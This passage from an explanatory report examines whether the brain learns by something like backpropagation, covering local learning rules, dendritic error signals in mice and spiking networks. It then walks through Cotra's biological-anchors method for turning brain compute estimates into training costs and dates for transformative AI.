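In the toy network of the first section, the middle unit B was inactive and needed no correction. Credit assignment is harder when both middle units are active and push the output in opposite directions. Suppose the inputs are still 1.0 and 0.5, the correct answer is 1.0, and A has an activation of 0.8 and a connection of 0.5 to the output, as before. B now has parameters of 0.2 and 0.6, so its activation is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its connection to the output is −0.4. The network's answer is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the error is 0.8.

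Backpropagation multiplies this error by each unit's connection to the output:

- A's error: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- B's error: 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32

A should therefore become more active and B less. With a step size of 0.1, A's input parameters rise from 0.6 to 0.64 and from 0.4 to 0.42, while B's fall from 0.2 to 0.168 and from 0.6 to 0.584. A's output connection rises from 0.5 to 0.564, and B's rises from −0.4 to −0.36. The new answer is about 0.31.

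In a deeper network the same calculation repeats, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input:

unit's error = slope × sum of (connection to each later unit × that unit's error)

The slope is how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. Here it is 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one. The result gives the gradient, a list of how much the network's error would change if each parameter rose slightly.

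A simpler rule would send the same error of 0.8 to both middle units. If only the middle units' parameters change, backpropagation raises the answer from 0.20 to 0.241. The simpler rule makes larger changes but raises it only to 0.210, because the change in B cancels four-fifths of the gain from the change in A.

### What neurons would have to do

Backpropagation uses B's output connection of −0.4 twice, once to carry B's activation forward and once to carry the error back. A synapse passes signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running the other way, and the two would have to stay equally strong as learning changed them. Etter calls this the weight transport problem and finds no biological evidence for such precise symmetry. The difficulty also grows with depth. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) point out in *μPC* that the update to any parameter depends on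 all the parameters further downstream, and a synapse has no obvious access to them.

Errors can also be negative, as B's is, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. It also usually can't excite some cells and inhibit others, a restriction known as Dale's principle. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) gets round both limits by using a pair of channels for each error. Activity in one channel strengthens a synapse and activity in the other weakens it. A's pair would carry 0.4 and 0, and B's would carry 0 and 0.32. The retina does something comparable, with separate pathways for light that gets brighter and light that gets dimmer. Abel and Ullman prove that their network can reproduce backpropagation's updates exactly, which is a good answer to the objection about signs. But the proof assumes that the forward and backward connections already match.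 Their rule keeps matching connections matched by making the same change to both, but it doesn't explain how they would come to match.

Backpropagation also has separate phases. The network first calculates its answer, then passes errors back, and the errors must not mix with the forward signals. A computer can finish one phase before starting the other, but an animal keeps receiving new signals from its senses and has to act on them while it learns.

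Because the phases are separate, each neuron's activity has to be stored until the error arrives. The computer keeps A's activation, 0.8, in memory after the forward pass, then multiplies it by the error to update the connection from A to the output. In a brain, the neuron might already be responding to something else by the time an error arrived, so something at the synapse would have to preserve a record of the earlier activity.

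Storage is a much bigger problem for sequences, such as speech or movement. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats each time step as another layer, so ten seconds of activity in one-millisecond steps would make 10,000 layers. The computer stores the activity at every step and then works backwards from the last step to the first. Brains replay some past activity during rest, and Etter discusses how this might help an animal learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Replay alone wouldn't be enough for backpropagation through time, because an error signal would also have to travel back through the replayed sequence.

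These objections are strong evidence that the brain does not run backpropagation the way a computer does, but much weaker evidence against the brain using a different process that makes similar changes to its synapses.

### Rules that neurons might follow

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that backward connections don't have to copy the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections. If these had strengths of 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B in the example above, B would receive an error of 0.8 instead of the −0.32 that backpropagation would give it, so its input parameters would move the wrong way. Changing only the middle units' parameters would then lower the answer from 0.20 to 0.17.

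But each step also raises B's forward connection, because the answer is too low and B is active. If training continues on this one example, the connection turns positive at the eleventh step, and from then on the random backward connection has the right sign. The forward connections have adapted to the backward ones, so no copying was needed. A related method gives each backward connection the correct sign but not the correct strength. Etter reports that in some cases this method came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large, widely used collection of labelled photographs.

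Predictive coding, which began as a theory of how the cortex processes visual input, replaces the backward pass by letting the network's activity settle. When it is used for training, each layer usually predicts the activity of the next. A chain with one input, one middle unit and one output shows how this works. The input is 1.0, the connection to the middle unit is 0.5 and the connection to the output is 1.0, so the network predicts 0.5 for both the middle unit and the output. The correct output is 1.0.

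Predictive coding fixes the output at 1.0 and lets the middle unit settle at the value that minimizes the sum of the two squared prediction errors. That value is 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1.0. Each connection now has an error of 0.25 and changes in proportion to that error and the activity of the sending unit, so the updates are local. In the standard equations, however, the output's error still travels back during settling through a connection as strong as the forward one, so this version doesn't solve the copying problem.

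In equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, the network first settles with only the input. Then a weak pull moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two settled states, divided by the strength of the pull.

In the same chain, a pull of strength 0.1 gives the middle unit an estimated error of 0.417, compared with 0.5 from backpropagation. A weaker pull of 0.01 gives 0.490, and the estimate becomes exact as the pull approaches zero. Settling once with a pull towards the answer and once with an equal push away from it also improves the estimate, giving 0.521 at strength 0.1. The method suits physical systems that settle by themselves, such as networks of electrical resistors, because the two states then don't have to be computed.

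Some theories use the shape of the neuron to explain how it could keep feedback separate from forward signals. The large pyramidal cells of the cortex receive forward signals near the cell body and feedback on distant dendrites. If that feedback carried the error, a cell could keep passing signals forward while it learned, whereas backpropagation sends signals forward and errors back at different times. The feedback might instead carry a target for the cell's activity, as in methods called target propagation.

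Three-factor rules, such as the one for the striatum described earlier, need the least wiring, because they combine the activity of the two neurons at a synapse with a diffuse chemical signal such as dopamine. Rewards often arrive seconds after the activity that earned them, so the synapse has to keep a fading trace of its recent activity, which dopamine can then turn into a lasting change. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) credits Izhikevich with showing in 2007 how a rule based on spike timing and dopamine could bridge the delay.

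A single chemical signal can't give A and B different errors, but the neurons can still learn from it if their activity varies between attempts. Synapses that were active before a good outcome grow stronger, and over many attempts the useful ones end up stronger than those that were active by chance.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine provides the closest known match between signalling in the brain and a machine-learning algorithm. Sutton and Barto's algorithm, temporal-difference learning, calculates an error at each moment:

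prediction error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose that an animal hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. At first the tone means nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the tone leads the animal to expect the juice, and the errors change:

- An unexpected tone: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1
- The juice that it expected: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
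- No juice when it expected some: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

The last two results, and the error of 1 for unexpected juice, fit the macaque recordings described earlier. Dopamine neurons fire at a steady rate when nothing surprising happens, and they signal a negative error by firing more slowly when the outcome is worse than expected.

Some dopamine neurons don't follow the theory, and the signals from those that do provide only part of the solution to the credit assignment problem. The prediction error shows whether things went better or worse than expected. Because it arrives at each moment, it also helps to identify which events mattered, but it doesn't show which of a billion synapses should change. For this reason the neuroscientist Mark Harnett, in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, calls learning from chemicals like dopamine workable but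 inefficient.

### Opposite signals in the mouse cortex

Harnett's group looked for more specific signals. Nobody knows how a particular neuron contributes to a natural skill such as playing the piano, so nobody can say what error it should receive. Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a skill and deciding what each neuron would contribute to it. They describe the work in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in February 2026.

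The researchers selected eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each mouse and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference between the groups' activity. Activity in the "plus" neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the "minus" neurons turned it away. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse received a drop of sugar water. They set the target so that the mouse's ordinary neural activity would reach it about half the time. All six mice improved, mainly because their minus neurons became less active.

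Researchers used a microscope to record each neuron's activity near the cell body and further out along its dendrite. The two usually became active together, but the dendrite's response was sometimes larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body. They treated this difference as evidence of a separate signal arriving at the dendrite.

The dendrites in the two groups changed in opposite directions, whereas they should have changed in the same direction if every neuron received the same error. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the plus neurons' dendrites responded relatively strongly and the minus neurons' relatively weakly, and this reversed when the pattern was moving away. The result held in all six mice. It also held when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. This check is important because the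 plus neurons' own activity helps to move the pattern towards the target.

The signals were weak. A program using the dendrites' responses from the last two seconds of a trial could predict success or failure with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the distant dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. This suggests that the mice needed the signals to learn, but the intervention also made the neurons active less often, which could have disrupted learning in some other way.

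Abel and Ullman cite the study as support for backpropagation-like learning. The study supports the idea that cortical neurons receive their own signals, with the appropriate sign, and is strong evidence against a single broadcast error being the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation specifically, because the signals followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say that the results would also fit a form of target propagation, and that the signals might control a neuron's activity from moment to moment without changing its synapses.

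The selected neurons also controlled the screen directly, so they were like the output unit of the toy network, for which credit assignment is easiest. Other neurons whose activity followed one of the two groups showed similar signals, but nobody has yet shown an error passing from one layer of the cortex to another.

### How well the rules train larger networks

However the brain learns, its method works in a very large network. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically motivated learning rules and found that they generally struggled on tasks harder than simple benchmarks. Much of the work since then has been an attempt to find out why.

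One reason is that the learning signal fades. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) found in *Error Highways* that in predictive coding the signal decays so quickly on its way from the output that layers deep inside the network hardly change. They added direct connections from the output error to some of those layers and trained networks of up to 128 layers. Innocenti and colleagues reached the same depth in 2025 by rescaling the signals between layers, after finding that activity tends to vanish or explode as it passes through many layers and that deep networks take much longer to settle. Both groups used easy tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), so the results are better evidence that such deep networks can be trained stably than that they can do harder tasks.

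The largest test so far used harder images, 1.28 million full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined predictive coding with equilibrium propagation to train a 10-layer network on these photographs. The correct category was missing from the network's top five choices for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.20% when the same network was trained with backpropagation. In the table, "top-5 error" is this measure, and "error" is the percentage of images for which the network's first choice was wrong.

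| Source | Rule and task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerjan and colleagues | Equilibrium propagation, full-size ImageNet | 13.23% top-5 error | 12.20% with backpropagation |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Equilibrium propagation, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 36.6% top-5 error | 36.5% with backpropagation |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Equilibrium propagation, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories) | 7.8% error | 8.0% with backpropagation |
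| Yamada and colleagues | Error diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 38.3% error | 30.9% with direct feedback alignment |
| Yamada and colleagues | Error diffusion, MNIST | 3.3% error | 2.4% with direct feedback alignment |

Equilibrium propagation's results are close to backpropagation's, and other training choices could matter far more than the learning rule. On the small ImageNet images, changing the formula that scores the network's answers reduced the top-5 error from 55.9% to 36.6%. Switching between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation changed it by only 0.1 percentage points.

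This is a big advance. The best earlier predictive coding results were on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 smaller images in 200 categories. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) came close to backpropagation there with 15 hidden layers. But the new result is still modest by the standards of current AI. AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, had a top-5 error of 15.3% on the same task. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, describes training very deep networks on ImageNet as the main challenge for local rules, "let alone" language models trained on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments).

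Local rules can also take more computation. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was equal to the number of layers. A 10-layer network therefore needs about ten sweeps through all its layers, and twice as many if it settles once with a pull and once with a push, whereas backpropagation needs one backward pass. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) reports that better starting values can make the two methods comparably efficient. But if the number of sweeps did grow with depth, the extra computation would be a serious problem for very deep networks.

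Yamada and colleagues imposed stricter biological limits. Their network obeys Dale's principle, and their learning rule, error diffusion, sends output errors straight to all the layers without copied or random backward connections. The network needs about four times as many parameters as an ordinary one of the same width, and its accuracy on photographs was poor, as the table shows. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through random connections, was more accurate but did not obey Dale's principle.

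Error diffusion did better in some tasks that involve learning from reward, scoring 5,494 against backpropagation's 3,520 in controlling a simulated running robot. But in Craftax, a game of open-ended exploration, it scored 20.9 against 27.0. The rule was also fragile. Removing one adjustment made almost no difference to digit recognition but reduced accuracy on the photographs from 61.7% to 13.8%. Success on one small task is therefore weak evidence that such a rule would work on another.

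### Training with spikes

Spiking networks copy the brain's signalling more closely. Their artificial neurons add up inputs over time and fire at a threshold, much as real ones do. But most of the large ones learn by a version of backpropagation, which limits what they can show about whether brain-like signalling leads to brain-like learning.

Backpropagation has trouble with all-or-nothing spikes. If a neuron's voltage peaks 5 millivolts below the threshold, a slightly stronger synapse might raise the peak by a tenth of a millivolt, but the neuron would still not fire. Because the output doesn't change, the gradient is zero and the synapse gets no correction. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes forward, but the backward calculation replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a neuron that nearly fired can receive a useful error.

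A spiking network can instead learn by a local rule that depends on the timing of spikes. But *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of network designs and training methods, finds that the spiking networks that scale rely on surrogate gradients. It reports the same pattern across the field, where networks now compute in many different ways but the largest still learn by backpropagation or a method closely derived from it.

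Neuromorphic chips, such as Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2, are built for spike-based signalling. They could save computation by doing work only when a spike arrives. At the firing rates Carlsmith uses for the brain, this would take 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer operations than updating every synapse each millisecond. The energy saving could be much smaller, because chips also use energy to store and move data.

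The saving would also apply more easily to running a trained network than to training it. Training with surrogate gradients has to store the network's activity and pass errors back through time, and much of that work happens even when neurons are silent. Al Mubasher and Awad note that neuromorphic hardware suits sparse spikes but doesn't by itself provide a learning rule that scales.

Physical versions of equilibrium propagation could in principle avoid this by letting the hardware settle and learn by itself. Researchers have demonstrated them in networks of resistors, memory devices called memristors and a D-Wave machine, but only at very small scales, according to Kerjan and colleagues. Their own ImageNet network ran on ordinary GPUs, and they say it's unclear whether hardware could carry out its settling process efficiently. The energy savings from training a large system this way are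 unproven, and they are hard to estimate from such small experiments.

### Gradients or something else?

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) argues that the cortex uses backpropagation. It first points out that researchers have proposed many ways to replace or simplify gradient-based training, but none has displaced it in the most capable systems. The cortex also has to adjust an enormous number of connections, so it probably needs a similarly powerful method. There are several long-standing proposals for how the brain could do backpropagation, although many scientists have regarded it as incompatible with biology since Francis Crick criticised it in 1989.

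This is a serious argument, but success on computers is imperfect evidence about brains. Today's chips handle large blocks of regular arithmetic well, which suits backpropagation, but they handle scattered local updates badly. A learning rule that works well in living tissue might therefore perform poorly on a GPU. Al Mubasher and Awad think the hardware has helped keep backpropagation dominant.

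*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) disagrees, arguing that backpropagated gradients have no known biological equivalent and that neurons have no direct access to errors further along the network. Chemical messages do travel backwards across synapses, but they are too slow and diffuse to carry precise errors. The dendrite experiment weakens this argument because it found signals that differed according to each neuron's role. The paper also objects that backpropagation violates Dale's principle, but Abel and Ullman's paired channels weaken that objection. Still, nobody has found a route through the cortex that could carry a gradient for each synapse.

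*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes a way for networks to learn without calculating or approximating gradients. A network with looping connections receives both an input and the correct answer while it settles into a state, and a local rule then strengthens that state. The network learned a harder version of MNIST this way, which shows that such rules can work, but the task is far too easy to show whether they could account for human learning.

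The cortex probably gives at least some neurons their own signed feedback, which makes a broadly gradient-like learning rule more likely than it looked a decade ago. The rule could still be one that nobody has thought of yet. The brain may also use several rules, relying more on dopamine in the striatum and more on dendritic feedback in the cortex.

If the brain approximates gradients, then engineers are already using the important part of its learning method. That would be encouraging for today's methods, but would offer no obvious way to improve them. Something else would largely have to explain why people learn from so much less data than machines do, perhaps inherited structure or the kind of experience people get. The extra computation for learning could also be modest by the standards of these estimates. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so learning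 would roughly triple the total, compared with the doubling in Carlsmith's estimate.

If the brain's learning rule is quite different from backpropagation, a machine using it might learn from far less data and need far less computation to train. The rule could also be worse than backpropagation, because it evolved under the limits of one-way synapses and noisy cells, while a computer can copy every parameter and store every activation exactly.

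## How is a brain estimate turned into a training cost and a date?

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of the compute needed to run a system as capable as the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much it would cost to train such a system and when a developer could afford it. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found her forecast the most informative, with some caveats.

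"TAI" stands for transformative AI. In its 2022 summary of the draft, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained that Cotra means a single trained model whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She has in mind a model that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

She first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimates when that training will be affordable, as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve. In both estimates, she assumes that compute is the main limit on AI progress.

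### The formula

Cotra considers six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might resemble the training compute. She gives most weight to three that use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

- F is the number of FLOP that the model performs per subjective second, meaning per second of experience at human speed.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K × Pᵅ is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters.
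- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

Multiplying the number of data points by H gives the total experience in seconds, and multiplying by F turns it into FLOP.

People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain and processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it performs the same number of FLOP per subjective second as a person. Speeding a model up therefore shortens the training without reducing the number of FLOP required.

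Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She included the factor of ten because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's.

She calculates P from F. Existing networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run from input to output). She guesses that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, or a tenth for fighter pilots, so a few passes a second should be enough. Carlsmith's estimated firing rates for synapses fall in a similar range.

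Together these figures give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expects developers to prefer fewer parameters because smaller models need less data. She uses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.

Her central value for α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. She sets the constant K at 1,700 in a worked example. With these values, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.

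The worked example is much smaller. Cotra asks what it would cost to train a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- Training compute: 3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ FLOP per second × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

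(Her draft has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, but its answer fits 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, this would cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much to teach a machine to learn games.

### How long is the horizon?

With the central values for the transformative model, each second of horizon length adds about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to the training compute. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is one word for a language model that predicts the next word, and two subjective years for a model that spends that long on a novel and is judged only at the end.

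Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She divides the range into three anchors:

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle of the range | Product of the central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
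| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The products are between 2 and 20 times higher than her medians. She doesn't multiply single numbers. She gives the terms wide and partly lopsided probability distributions, and the median of the result needn't equal the product of the central values. (The draft also prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but a middle value of one year requires a lower end of 1.7 weeks, which is the figure that Epoch AI gives.)

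The difference between the short and long medians is a factor of ten million, and almost all of it comes from H.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with the slowness of machine learning. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. She thinks a transformative model would have to learn new jobs or new fields of research about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers could soon write such an efficient algorithm by hand, because decades of use had not made the standard training method dramatically better at learning from little data.

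The likely alternative is meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Finding out which of two similar models learns better requires letting both learn something. In evolution, animals were compared in this way over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra uses that length of time as the default horizon for meta-learning, although she calls this default "naive".

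She also describes several ways in which developers might shorten the horizon:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later. Small children do their homework for immediate approval, and the benefit arrives years afterwards.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train on the result. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way.
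- Lessons from short tasks may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
- Doing well over a short horizon may be enough. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota, beat people with a horizon of about two minutes in games that Cotra says last about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

Long-term lessons may also be simple. In one of her examples, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and to learn that walking left is rewarded after 10,000 steps. Learning to control the body might take an enormous number of one-step data points, and learning to walk left only a few 10,000-step ones. If one data point in 10,000 is about walking left, the average horizon is (9,999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 10,000, or about 2 steps. If it's one in 100, the average is about 101 steps.

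This average depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tries a model with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. If the fraction is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it's 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer. Nobody had measured this fraction for a task nearly as hard as hers, and she says she's very unsure which mix is right. The formula makes the training compute look more measurable than it was, because although F at least starts from neurons and synapses, H depends on judgements about tasks that no machine could yet do.

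### One human lifetime

The lifetime anchor doesn't need H at all. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity. At her central estimate for the brain, this comes to:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which Cotra estimates cost around $1 million. The brain's total is ten times larger, at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thinks a machine would need more computation than a person, so she multiplies the brain's total by about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, though she admits the factor is somewhat arbitrary. She has four reasons for the increase.

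Three AI systems had already trained on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and none of them was transformative. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading, or 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience and OpenAI Five on about 200.

An inefficient design also raises training compute in two ways. A model that needs ten times as many FLOP/s as the brain will usually have ten times as many parameters, and those parameters need more data. Multiplying F by ten therefore raises training compute almost a hundredfold.

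Cotra's next reason draws on Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks training a model is more like manufacturing machines than running them.

Evolution may give babies a head start, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects move. A machine might have to learn these things from scratch, or its developers might need trial and error to build them in.

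The figures for experience are the best evidence of the four, because they describe how machines learned in 2020. But a machine can use a lot of data without using a lot of compute. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 was therefore trained on 100 lifetimes of reading with about a tenth of the computation Cotra estimates for one human lifetime, because it used far fewer FLOP per second of experience than a brain. The comparison with manufacturing seems much weaker, since the cost of making a solar panel has no obvious bearing on how much computation it takes to train a network.

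Cotra then rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. She reasons that if 10²³ FLOP or a little more were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or one close enough to have a massive economic effect. The adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and it raises the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

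This is a good argument about the algorithms that companies had in 2020, but it doesn't apply to algorithms that nobody had found yet, because no company could have made money from them.

Byrnes, who gave the low estimate of the brain's FLOP/s described earlier, argues that one lifetime is the right comparison for training. He expects engineers to write a learning algorithm similar to the brain's, and the system would then learn from experience, as a child does. At his ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a billion seconds of learning would take 10²³ FLOP, the same amount used to train AlphaStar.

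Cotra thinks the lifetime anchor would most plausibly turn out to be right if a transformative model needed only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, with about as many parameters and a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. Her formula then gives between about 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. She considers such a small model quite unlikely, because it would have to be much more efficient than the brain. But Byrnes's adjustments lead to almost exactly 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

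Cotra and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Cotra asks what would have worked in 2020 if researchers had two to five years to design the system. For that question, the enormous amount of data that existing models need is strong evidence against the idea that a single lifetime of training would be enough. Byrnes asks about a system whose learning algorithm may not exist yet. If he is right, affordable hardware has existed for some time, and the date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, which estimates of the brain's compute can't predict. His position also requires engineers to supply whatever a newborn brain gets from evolution, and nobody knows how much that is.

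### Weighing six anchors

Cotra's other two anchors come from the genome and from evolution. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but with only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. These are the medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
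|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these would be enough | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgements. She starts with the anchor that requires the most computation, evolution, and gives a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough. One reason is that existing programs had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. She thinks it about 80% likely that the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less would be enough. She calls this anchor a cautious default because it assumes a model that uses computing power slightly less efficiently than the brain, with ordinary data requirements and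 no shortcuts.

That leaves 80% to divide among five anchors. She considers the medium horizon the most likely because the shortcuts described above might plausibly reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would require a factor of 100,000 to a million. Even so, she gives the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the cost of training. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, with the same total for the three.)

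The lifetime anchor gets only 5%, because it conflicts both with the market argument and with the amount of data that machines were using.

The resulting estimates of training compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. The middle of the range is still fairly stable. The three anchors that require the least compute together have 35% of the weight, so the median falls near the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander says that keeping only this anchor would barely change the forecast. The date therefore depends heavily on the guess that one useful lesson takes hours or days.

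### From compute to a year

To turn the training cost into a date, Cotra needs to know how quickly the affordable amount of compute will grow and how quickly the required amount will fall. Epoch AI sets out her assumptions:

- The price of a FLOP halves about every 2.5 years, and the improvement levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She bases the limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
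- Algorithmic progress halves the required compute every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

She starts the forecast in 2025 because she expects spending to rise especially fast before then.

The algorithmic assumption rests mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy from 2012. By 2019 a newer network needed 44 times less, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she explains that researchers can directly improve a program's score on a narrow test, but not the performance of a transformative model that doesn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She says she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them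 than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

For the medium-horizon anchor she has the requirement halve every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A rough version of the calculation shows how the trends combine. Suppose that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, that a developer can spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and that the US economy roughly doubles between 2020 and 2045:

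| Year | FLOP per dollar | Budget | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $400 billion | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

In 2025 the developer can afford less than a ten-millionth of what training requires. By 2040 it can afford about a sixth, and by the mid-2040s all of it.

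While all three trends continue, the gap shrinks tenfold about every 2.4 years. By 2040 the algorithms can improve no further, and soon afterwards the budget can grow only as fast as the economy. If cheaper hardware were the only improvement left, a tenfold gain would take more than eight years. An error in the brain estimate would therefore shift a late date much more than an early one.

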